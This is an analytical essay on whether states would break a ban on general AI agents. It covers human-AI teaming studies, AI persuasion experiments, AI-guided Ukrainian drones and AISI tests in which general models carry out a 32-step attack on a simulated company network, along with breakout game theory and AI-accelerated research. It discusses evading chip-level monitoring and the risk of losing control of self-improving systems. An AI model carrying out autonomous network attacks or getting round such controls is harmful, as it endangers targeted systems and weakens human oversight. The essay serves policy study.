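Computer-assisted chess, in which a person plays with a program's help, has gone through both stages. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the playing and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more wins came from a person's mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, and people's contribution shrank largely to preparing opening moves before the game. The account is short, gives no game statistics and is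 part of an argument for agents, but the sequence is plausible for a game with clear rules and quick results.

Experiments in other fields can test whether the same thing happens there if they compare a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines many such experiments. It reports results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations so that researchers can pool results measured on different scales.

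An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024, covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with AI from before chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the second result depended on which partner was stronger. The team beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

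The 2026 update covers generative AI, which writes text, code or images, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons include AI working alone, and in those the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 36th percentile of that better partner's results.

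That figure should be treated with some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. The experiments also vary enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the teams, since it sets them against whichever partner scored better in each experiment, and that score includes some luck. Still, the earlier analysis, for which researchers extracted the data themselves, found a pattern in the same direction.

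Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits better with Drexler's picture, in which people describe what they want and systems do the technical work, than with having a person double-check every answer.

### Medicine

Several medical studies compare clinicians alone, AI alone, and the two together. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In every one, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than AI alone. On a coding benchmark built for collaboration, however, people and AI together did better than either alone.

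In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Each did better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did best. But the AI had learned from the same scoring standard that the researchers used to grade the results, which gave it an advantage that would not matter to a doctor treating a patient.

For a ban, the size of the gap between AI alone and people with AI matters more than which does better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of a judgment task in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and AI alone 73%. Giving people the tool added 14 of the 18 percentage points that full automation would have added.

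Those last points were lost because people were poor at deciding when to trust the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted correct advice from the AI, and another study in which AI help made some readers better and others worse. Training or better-designed tools might recover part of the loss, or a hospital could send the AI the cases it handles well and leave the others to doctors.

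Khosravi and Huo also point out that an organisation sees only the results of the arrangement it uses. To learn what the AI alone would have decided, a hospital has to run the case again. A ban would make this problem worse, because nobody could lawfully run a general agent to find out what it would add. A government would have to guess the value gap, and one that expected a rival to cheat might guess high.

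### Persuasion at machine speed

The largest recent comparison of people with AI is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations in which a person or an AI system tried to change somebody's view on a British policy question or, in the last experiment, to raise money for charity.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, possibly by chance, and still trailed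 the AI by 4.1 points.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded, whether or not the claims were accurate.

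In the charity experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Both effects had vanished about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered a new chance to donate. The effects on political views also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

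Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that autonomous AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people using simple tools at persuading others to act against their own interests. These results are some evidence against that prediction, but giving away part of a small bonus is a mild test of it, and coaching people before a conversation is not the same as helping them during it.

A debater with live help could read the AI's messages and then send them. Reading 294 words takes a little over a minute, so the debater would save some time on each message and could keep the length and facts of the AI's messages. If the number of claims is what persuades people, such a debater might match the AI in a single conversation. By removing the debater, a state would gain more conversations, because a person can approve only so many messages a day. In this way, mass persuasion is much like the email example.

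### Which jobs resemble which example

Jobs that consist of exchanging text or data in large volumes, such as persuasion, trading, customer service and sorting documents, are most like the emails. In these jobs the person does hold the tools back, and by more as the tools improve. But Aguirre's test would allow narrow autonomous programs to do much of this work, so a state would have little reason to break a ban based on that test to get the work done, though it would have a strong reason to break a ban that required human approval of everything.

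Drug trials, construction, farming and power generation are more like product development, where physical processes delay everyone. So are several of Restrepo's likely bottlenecks, including energy and the delivery of goods. He assumes that computers can control whatever machines the work needs, but a state that had just built its first general agent would still have to build the machines. Until it did, the agent's advantage would be smallest in some of the work that growth most depends on.

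Translation is an example of work that people can check quickly or by sampling. Software with thorough automatic tests may be becoming similarly easy to check, and so may engineering design, where one program can simulate what another proposes. An agent has only a small advantage in these jobs if checking keeps up with production. If checking falls behind, a company has to accept either slower work or less control.

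This leaves varied office work that narrow programs do not cover, such as running a project, settling a dispute with a supplier or directing research. (AI research is a special case, because speeding it up also shortens the time needed to break out.) The person's part in these jobs is large and changes from day to day, so only a general agent could take it over. People may also still be the stronger partner in these jobs, and the 2024 analysis found that in such cases people and their tools together did better than either alone. A state that replaced its project managers with slightly less able agents would get faster but worse decisions. It would clearly gain only once the agents were about as good as the people they replaced, or if it cared more about deciding early than deciding correctly.

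## Military value: speed, autonomy and the size of a decisive lead

Commanders often care more about deciding early than about deciding perfectly, because targets move and enemies shoot back. Armies are therefore likely to want a fast agent even if it makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. But an army can get a lot of speed from AI that a ban would allow, so a general agent's military value is only what it adds beyond that.

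Decision-support software sorts information and suggests targets, while people decide what to attack. Narrow autonomous weapons, such as a drone that steers itself into a tank, carry out part or all of an attack without a person. They can do nothing else, so Aguirre's test would allow them. A general agent might choose a refinery to attack, find a route past the air defences, break into the network that runs the radar and order replacements for the drones it used.

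Decision support has already saved a lot of time in Ukraine. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system, and software from the American company Palantir scan drone video and satellite images and show commanders the likely targets. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that such tools have cut the decision loop from days to minutes. An agent that decided instantly could save only those last minutes, which matter when the target is a truck driving away but not when it is a bridge.

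### Drones that finish the attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that carries explosives and sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. Portable jammers can block the radio within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, so the pilot often loses the drone in its last seconds of flight. With AI guidance, the pilot selects the vehicle on the screen from outside the jammers' range and flips a switch. A camera and a small computer on the drone then track the vehicle and steer the drone into it without a radio link. One Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

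This description comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Other estimates of how often the drones hit their targets come from a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a 2025 Euromaidan Press summary of a Forbes article, and a 2026 DroneXL article that quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a drone made by a company of former Google head Eric Schmidt.

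| Who gave the figure | Drones piloted by radio | Drones with AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% (a prediction) |
| Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS, 2025 | 10–20%, and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Developers cited by Forbes, 2025 | at most 50%, because jamming stops at least half | 80% |
| The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet | – | over 70% |

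None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. CSIS relies on interviewees from several military organisations and companies who agreed that its numbers were right. People had also predicted the 80% figure before anyone reported it as a result. By early 2025, Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly 2 million drones of all kinds built the year before. The interviewees may therefore have been repeating a common expectation as much as counting hits.

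The figures also depend on what counts as a hit and who is flying. CSIS says AI guidance usually brings a drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the tank's weakest point. By its figures, guidance makes a highly skilled pilot between 1.4 and 2.7 times as likely to hit, and an ordinary pilot between 3.5 and 8 times as likely. Much of the benefit is that soldiers need less skill, and they can learn to use the guidance in between half an hour and a day.

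But the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit told Forbes that his tests had given mixed results, and an operator quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles on rough ground. Later reports are more favourable. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank that he could not have made without the guidance. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), the journalist David Axe writes that AI guidance spread through short-range drones in 2025, and that longer-range drones used it to attack Russian supply convoys from spring 2026. He gives no hit rates, but an army at war would probably not keep buying guidance that failed. The improvement is probably large, though the 80% figure is uncertain.

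Fibre-optic drones can also defeat jamming, because a thin cable that unrolls in flight carries the pilot's commands and there is no radio signal to block. Ukraine began experimenting with these drones in 2022, but Russia was the first to make them in large numbers, from November 2024. An industry figure told Euromaidan Press that the cable had turned out far more effective than AI targeting. The cable makes a drone heavier and slower and usually limits its range to between 10 and 25 kilometres, and each drone still needs a pilot. But the comparison shows that part of the advantage of autonomy is that it avoids an unreliable radio link, and an army can solve that problem without giving up human control.

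### What soldiers still do

CSIS and Kostiuk et al. both report that people still decide whom to attack. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, but people steered all of them remotely.

Approving strikes takes little labour. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, or about 6,700 a day. If a person needed one minute to confirm each target, confirming them all would take about 110 hours a day, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts. (The real number would be higher, because the targets are spread along a long front and appear at all hours.) So the main drawback of keeping a person in charge is delay. Narrow guidance already removes that delay in the final seconds, when it matters most.

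The pressure to let machines decide as well may still grow. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* says that the US Air Force found it very hard to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and that the remaining human checks were becoming rubber stamps. But that pressure would lead to more autonomous drones, which need not be general AI. The understanding that Scott Bessent described in November 2026, which covers "major military actions", would probably not prevent this shift.

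Planning drone strikes takes more people than approving them. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly much of its route by itself. But before a long-range mission, analysts and intelligence officers plot a path around Russian air defences, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, with a minute-by-minute schedule, satellite pictures and details of enemy radar. He also has to consider the wind and any pipes in front of the target. A general agent could prepare hundreds of such plans at once and revise them when a radar moved.

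Learning to combine weapons takes longer still. In 2022 and 2023, Ukraine's explosive sea drones mostly attacked single ships. By 2025, commanders could send several groups of drone boats at once, each with its own job, together with aerial drones, cruise missiles and jamming. Kostiuk and colleagues cite estimates that sea drones, aerial drones and missiles have disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet. Engineers, intelligence services and soldiers took about three years to learn to fight this way. An AI agent that could work out such tactics in a few months would provide a large military gain that decision support and self-steering drones do not. However, there is no comparable evidence that an AI system can do this.

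### An attack on a simulated network

The evidence on hacking is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. It first reported a model completing the whole attack in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is general-purpose. By May, a newer version had done better and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The May results also include a second network, Cooling Tower, built around the systems that control industrial equipment.

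| Model | Reported | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the progress extends beyond one family of models. Other companies have released models since May, so better results are probably possible today.

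In a long attack, a small gain in reliability can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

AISI says its test networks are easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody watches them for intruders, they lack some common security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The models also start inside the network, and AISI tells them to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview, once given access, can attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own. It can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower also showed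 little about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching them.

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a personal blog post, calculates that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview did in April. That may be right at April's prices, but an army short of hackers would pay more for a model it can run a thousand times.

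### Knowledge or independence

Nearly all the gain from AI guidance in drones comes from the software's ability to keep guiding them after the radio fails, even though it contains very little knowledge.

Hacking depends much more on knowledge. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on single tasks that usually only experts can do, and an adviser with the same skill could tell a human operator what to type. AISI did not test people working with such an adviser, so its results don't show how much of the full attack depended on the model acting alone. The reliability calculation gives a rough idea. A model that fails at 3.7% of the steps averages a little over one mistake in 32 steps. If a person could usually correct its mistakes, the two would finish the attack together far more often than 30% of the time.

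They would also be slower. If the operator needed five minutes to read and carry out the advice for each step, the attack would take 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. Attacking 1,000 networks would take about 2,700 hours, which seventeen people could work in a month. A state could therefore get much of the value of an autonomous hacker from a permitted adviser and a small team if the networks were undefended. Five minutes a step might be too slow against a network whose defenders react within minutes, and autonomy would matter more there. AISI is building defended networks, and tests on them would help show how much a state could gain by breaking a ban.

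A program that did nothing but hack would be narrow, so Aguirre's test might allow it even if it acted alone. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, and nobody seems to have shown that a narrow program could match them at hacking.

### When a small lead could be decisive

Military advantages are usually temporary, but some people expect AI to be an exception. Aarne and Petrie explain why in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The guarantees in the title are secure processors attached to AI chips, which could stop the chips from running forbidden programs or prove to other countries how the chips have been used.

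A state that leads in AI can use it to build better AI and to speed up its other research, so its lead may grow. The size of its advantage depends on how fast AI improves. A state that is six months ahead has 2.8 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Aarne and Petrie think rivals might be unable to catch up while such growth lasted, and that the growth might eventually lead to weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence.

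They then ask when a state would break an agreement to get that lead. In their model, two states have agreed to limit AI, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it and the other finds out, both race until one wins. Winning is worth w, while losing, or a disaster that harms both, is worth 0. Let d be the chance of disaster and f the chance that the state which broke the agreement first would win if there were no disaster. Keeping the agreement is better if

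w × (1 − d) × f < 1

Rapid detection keeps f close to 50%, because the other state starts racing almost immediately. Slow detection raises it. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Value of winning (w) | Chance of disaster (d) | Breaking first pays if f is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | never pays |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider w at most 1.5 and d at least 10% reasonable, and think detection could be fast enough to keep f below 74%. But a leader who thinks winning is worth three times as much as the agreement would race even if detection were instant. (Their paper also says that breaking out never pays once d exceeds 1/w. Their own formula gives 1 − 1/w, which is the same only when w is 2. When w is 3, the chance of disaster has to exceed 67%, not 33%.)

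The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%, because a failed attempt would be less bad.

The other state can catch up more easily if the chips only report what they are doing, because it can use its own chips without limits as soon as it detects cheating. If the chips enforce the rules, the cheater may have spent years secretly learning to bypass the locks, and the other state would need time to do the same. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements that rely on reporting to be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage, which they did not find plausible in 2025. Reporting also leaves both states with chips they could immediately use for forbidden work, so the race after the agreement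 collapsed could be very fast.

### Why a lead might not last

The model assumes that somebody wins. If winning makes a state only slightly better off, w is close to 1 and the state has little reason to cheat. Several things might keep w close to 1.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious limit on what a military lead can achieve. A state that is far ahead in drones and hacking still can't safely invade a country that can destroy its cities. To remove that threat, it would need something like highly advanced missile defence, or a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons. Such systems would probably be large and hard to hide, and the two superpowers limited missile defence by treaty during the Cold War. But Aarne and Petrie also worry about technologies nobody has thought of yet. A state that waited for one to appear might by then be far behind in everything else and have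 less influence, even with its nuclear weapons. So deterrence probably protects a lagging state for some time, and gives it a reason to make demands early.

Turning better software into better forces is also slow. Ukraine needed guided drones urgently and had many companies competing to make them, yet AI guidance became common only in 2025. A state at peace would probably move more slowly. Fitting one company's guidance kit to a new type of drone takes between several weeks and a month. Shield AI, an American manufacturer, received an order for more than 200 reconnaissance drones when it could make 120 a year.

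Rivals adapt in the meantime. Russian jamming cut the accuracy of American Excalibur artillery shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Russia overtook Ukraine in fibre-optic drones, which Ukraine had tried first. Ukrainian companies say that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though encrypted software takes much longer. According to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, Russian engineers took apart a captured Bumblebee and examined its chips. The Kyiv Independent reported that by 2026 Ukraine's drones had helped to bring Russian advances largely to a halt. That is a substantial advantage, but it has not ended the war.

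All of these examples come from a war between two countries with similar technology. A general agent that also did research might stay ahead of its imitators, although the danger of losing control of it would probably grow with the lead.

Secrecy slows a cheater further. Aarne and Petrie observe that a company could not release a secretly trained model without revealing the training, and would be unlikely to spend huge sums on a model it could not sell. An army has a similar problem. To use an agent throughout its forces, it has to connect the agent to its networks, test it in exercises and teach officers to work with it, and each step adds people who could reveal the breach. Limiting the agent to a few users makes it easier to hide but reduces the military advantage it provides.

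Hacking is the main exception, since it needs no new weapons and few people, and the victim may not know who did it. Aarne and Petrie mention hacking, persuasion and brilliant strategy as possible advantages that would not require new machines. A lead in these could take effect before a rival had time to respond. But AISI's results are from undefended networks, and there is no public evidence that any AI could disable a well-defended country.

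### Weapons that a general agent could take over

In a single attack, a general agent can hardly improve on permitted AI once a cheap module can guide a drone into a truck. The agent may even do worse, because a large model would usually have to run in a data centre and send its orders by radio, and jamming would stop those orders just as it stops a pilot's. Small programs on the drones would still have to make the final approach.

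A general agent would probably be most useful for planning and coordination, however, and better drones make good planning worth more. If an army has 1,000 drones and 15% of them hit, an agent that chose targets twice as valuable would add the equivalent of 150 hits. With guidance that hits 75% of the time, the same planning would add the equivalent of 750 hits, five times as many. The gain would be smaller if the army ran out of valuable targets, or if the enemy's own guided drones and interceptors stopped more of the attacks.

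Militaries that use permitted AI also build much of what such an agent would need. Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Its military increasingly requires drones and reconnaissance systems to send their data to shared networks, so that commanders can see the whole battlefield. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, describes a scheme that gives units points for each verified strike, which they can exchange for more drones. The ministry counts more than a million targets hit by drones in 2026, and says the scheme helps it find the most effective technologies and units. A new agent could learn from these records of the war before it is first used.

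Taking over these forces would not be simple, because Ukraine's software is a collection of separate tools that can keep working when some of them fail, and guidance modules have to match particular aircraft. But a state could connect an agent to such a system much faster than it could build the system, so slow procurement would no longer limit a cheater's lead as much.

Permitted military AI therefore probably prepares the way for a general agent more than it replaces one. It reduces what an agent could add to each strike, but increases what an agent could add by directing thousands of them. It also lets a state use that advantage sooner, because an army that already had millions of networked weapons would mostly need the agent, while an army with few would have to build them before an agent could give it much power on the battlefield.

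## How permitted progress shortens the time needed to break out

A general agent can become more tempting to build even if its value hasn't risen. In the earlier example, finishing was worth 10 on average to the actor, and being stopped meant a loss of 40. Breaking out is worthwhile only if the actor's chance of finishing is above 40/(40 + 10), or 80%.

The chance of finishing a secret project depends a lot on how long it takes. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the project in any month. The chance that it escapes detection is 29% if it takes two years, 54% if it takes one year, and 86% if it takes three months. The three-month project's odds are enough to tempt the actor, although the resulting agent is no better. Shorter projects usually cost less too, but the formula leaves that cost out.

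A ban might let companies keep buying chips, researchers find better ways to train models, AI do more of the research, and general models get closer to being able to act on their own. Each of these would shorten the time needed to break out.

### More chips

Companies can still buy chips during a pause in training. They need them to run the permitted tools, and they need more as better tools attract more customers. The same chips could train a new model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of options for slowing American AI companies, starts with a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute to run existing models. They would keep the chips they needed to start training again.

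*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips multiplies by about 3.3 each year. At that rate it would be about 390 times as large after five years. A pause would probably slow this growth because companies would need fewer chips for experiments, and shortages of power or money may slow it anyway. But if permitted tools sold well, the revenue would keep paying for more chips.

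Inspectors could watch most AI compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about Plan A, report the claim that about 99% of it sits in large data centres that countries can declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But during a pause the open projects stand still, so even a slow covert project could eventually pass them. The remaining 1% would also grow with the total. If the total kept growing at 3.3 times a year, 1% of it after five years would be nearly four times the whole stock of today.

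A state that openly leaves the ban can switch its data centres back to training, so Scher and colleagues accept that breakout could be quick. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to break out if everyone had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

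### Better methods

Training also takes less compute because researchers find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The last column of this table applies each rate to the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assuming the limit stays the same for five years. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

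| What the estimate covers | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After five years, 10^24 FLOP achieves what this much does now |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining, the largest models (2025) | 2.5 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The whole training process (2025) | 3.5 | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| The whole training process (2026) | 10 | 10^29 |

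The estimates for language models cluster around a factor of 3 a year. The newest is much higher, but nobody outside the companies can check it well, because there is little reliable data on how much compute they have used since 2024. A longer record supports the lower figures: better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

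This trend is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research. At a threefold improvement each year, Scher and colleagues argue, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors need to watch would also shrink threefold each year. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could monitor those or should try. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of normal progress. With slow progress, governments could at least see the agreement weakening, but another jump might come without warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current training does, in which case limits on chips would hardly matter.

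The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without inspection. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about eight years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 12 days after five years. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement estimated for small models, they would still need about a year. If methods do improve more slowly at small scale, hidden projects benefit least, and the case for banning research is weaker than it would be at the threefold rate.

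Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). Starting from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. Companies have since trained models with more compute than that which still did not match people at everything, so the figure describes what much better methods might achieve. He also noted that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year, which is close to later estimates for language models.

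Barnett, like Scher and colleagues in the MIRI draft, thought a lasting ban would have to stop research as well as large training runs. Barnett thought this would take unprecedented surveillance and suppress what people normally regard as free speech. Scher and colleagues think a narrow restriction would be enough, with exceptions for systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars. Under their draft, inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. But the exceptions might still allow progress toward general AI, because a better way to train a driving system could turn out to be a better way to train a general model.

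The time needed to break out also depends on whether researchers can find better methods without much compute. Barnett thought that small experiments and published ideas were enough. Cunningham and colleagues say that progress has historically depended on growing compute, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A strict limit on compute would therefore slow the search for better methods too. It would slow some work much less, such as improving the software that turns a model into an agent. That software can be a few hundred lines of code, and testing a new version takes far less compute than training a model.

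### AI that helps to build AI

Legal coding and research tools can also help people build an illegal agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them into text editors, and that in 2025 and 2026 coding agents began to write and edit whole files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review of the code is now the company's bottleneck, much as it was for the developers on GitHub.

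OpenAI has published similar evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduces a chart from the company's September report that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

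These figures show how much the companies use AI, but it is harder to tell how much faster their research has become. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic has reported a figure of about 4 from its own staff. People often misjudge their own productivity, and the companies gain from sounding advanced.

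A direct test gave less impressive results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. Interviews with two of the main contributors and an AI model's estimates suggested that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed. METR then gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that they made only small contributions. Models have improved quickly since the spring, so the result may be out of date.

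*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples and is best at picking the low-hanging ones. A secret project might need little more than that if it only has to catch up with a capability others have already reached. It can then use known methods, and current tools are best at carrying those out.

AI could help a secret project much more if better AI sped up research, which improved training methods and so produced still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would accelerate without more people or chips. Their question is relevant to a secret project, which can't easily hire staff or buy hardware.

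They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their figures, a 15% improvement in training efficiency raises the score by about one point. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, because research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. So for a one-point gain to produce the next point, it has to make research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, based on reports of engineers' productivity.

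At 9%, one point of progress eventually leads to about 0.6 of another point, which leads to 0.34 of another, and so on, until the loop fades at a total of about 2.4 points. At 12% the total would be about 4.5 points, and above 15% the loop would no longer fade. A hidden project with a fixed number of chips would therefore slow down today, but a moderate improvement in research tools might be enough to change that. Cunningham and colleagues think this percentage has been rising.

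The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. In a note METR (2026) posted about an earlier version, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

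An acceleration might also be too narrow to produce a general agent. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may become very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a training program run faster, without improving much at other work. Even the gains in training could stop early. If half the cost of training lies in steps that AI cannot improve, making the other half free only doubles efficiency. A secret project might do part of the work very quickly and then need human researchers for the rest.

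Automated research could also make success less valuable. Anthropic warns that systems able to build their own successors may raise the risk of people losing control. A small team that lets AI do most of the work has fewer people to notice problems, so a tool that raises q may also raise r. Drexler expected automated research to work without any general agent, and if he is right, a ban could permit such research.

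### A model that is not allowed to act

Some bans would permit broad, highly capable models as long as people, not the models, act on the answers. Much of a general agent would then already exist legally. A cheater would still have to add software that lets the model use a computer and keep track of a long task, and perhaps train it to work without help.

How long a cheater needs depends on how much of an agent's training goes into teaching it to act. Suppose a permitted model took 10^27 FLOP to train. If teaching it to act takes only 0.1% of an agent's training, the share Barak gave for the adapter on GPT-3.5, the cheater needs about 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could supply in less than two weeks. If the share is 10%, the same chips would need about three years, and 10,000 of them nearly four months. The current share is probably well above 0.1%, but companies publish little about this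 stage of training, including, as Cunningham and colleagues note, how its results improve with compute.

Many of the best models of 2026 would need no conversion, because their developers already train them to act. When the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's general model, attack a simulated network, it mostly had to tell the model what to do. A ban that started from such models would have to forbid some uses of systems already capable of them. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once a dangerous model exists, they write, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive inspections. Barnett added that a trained system is easy to copy and might run on consumer devices.

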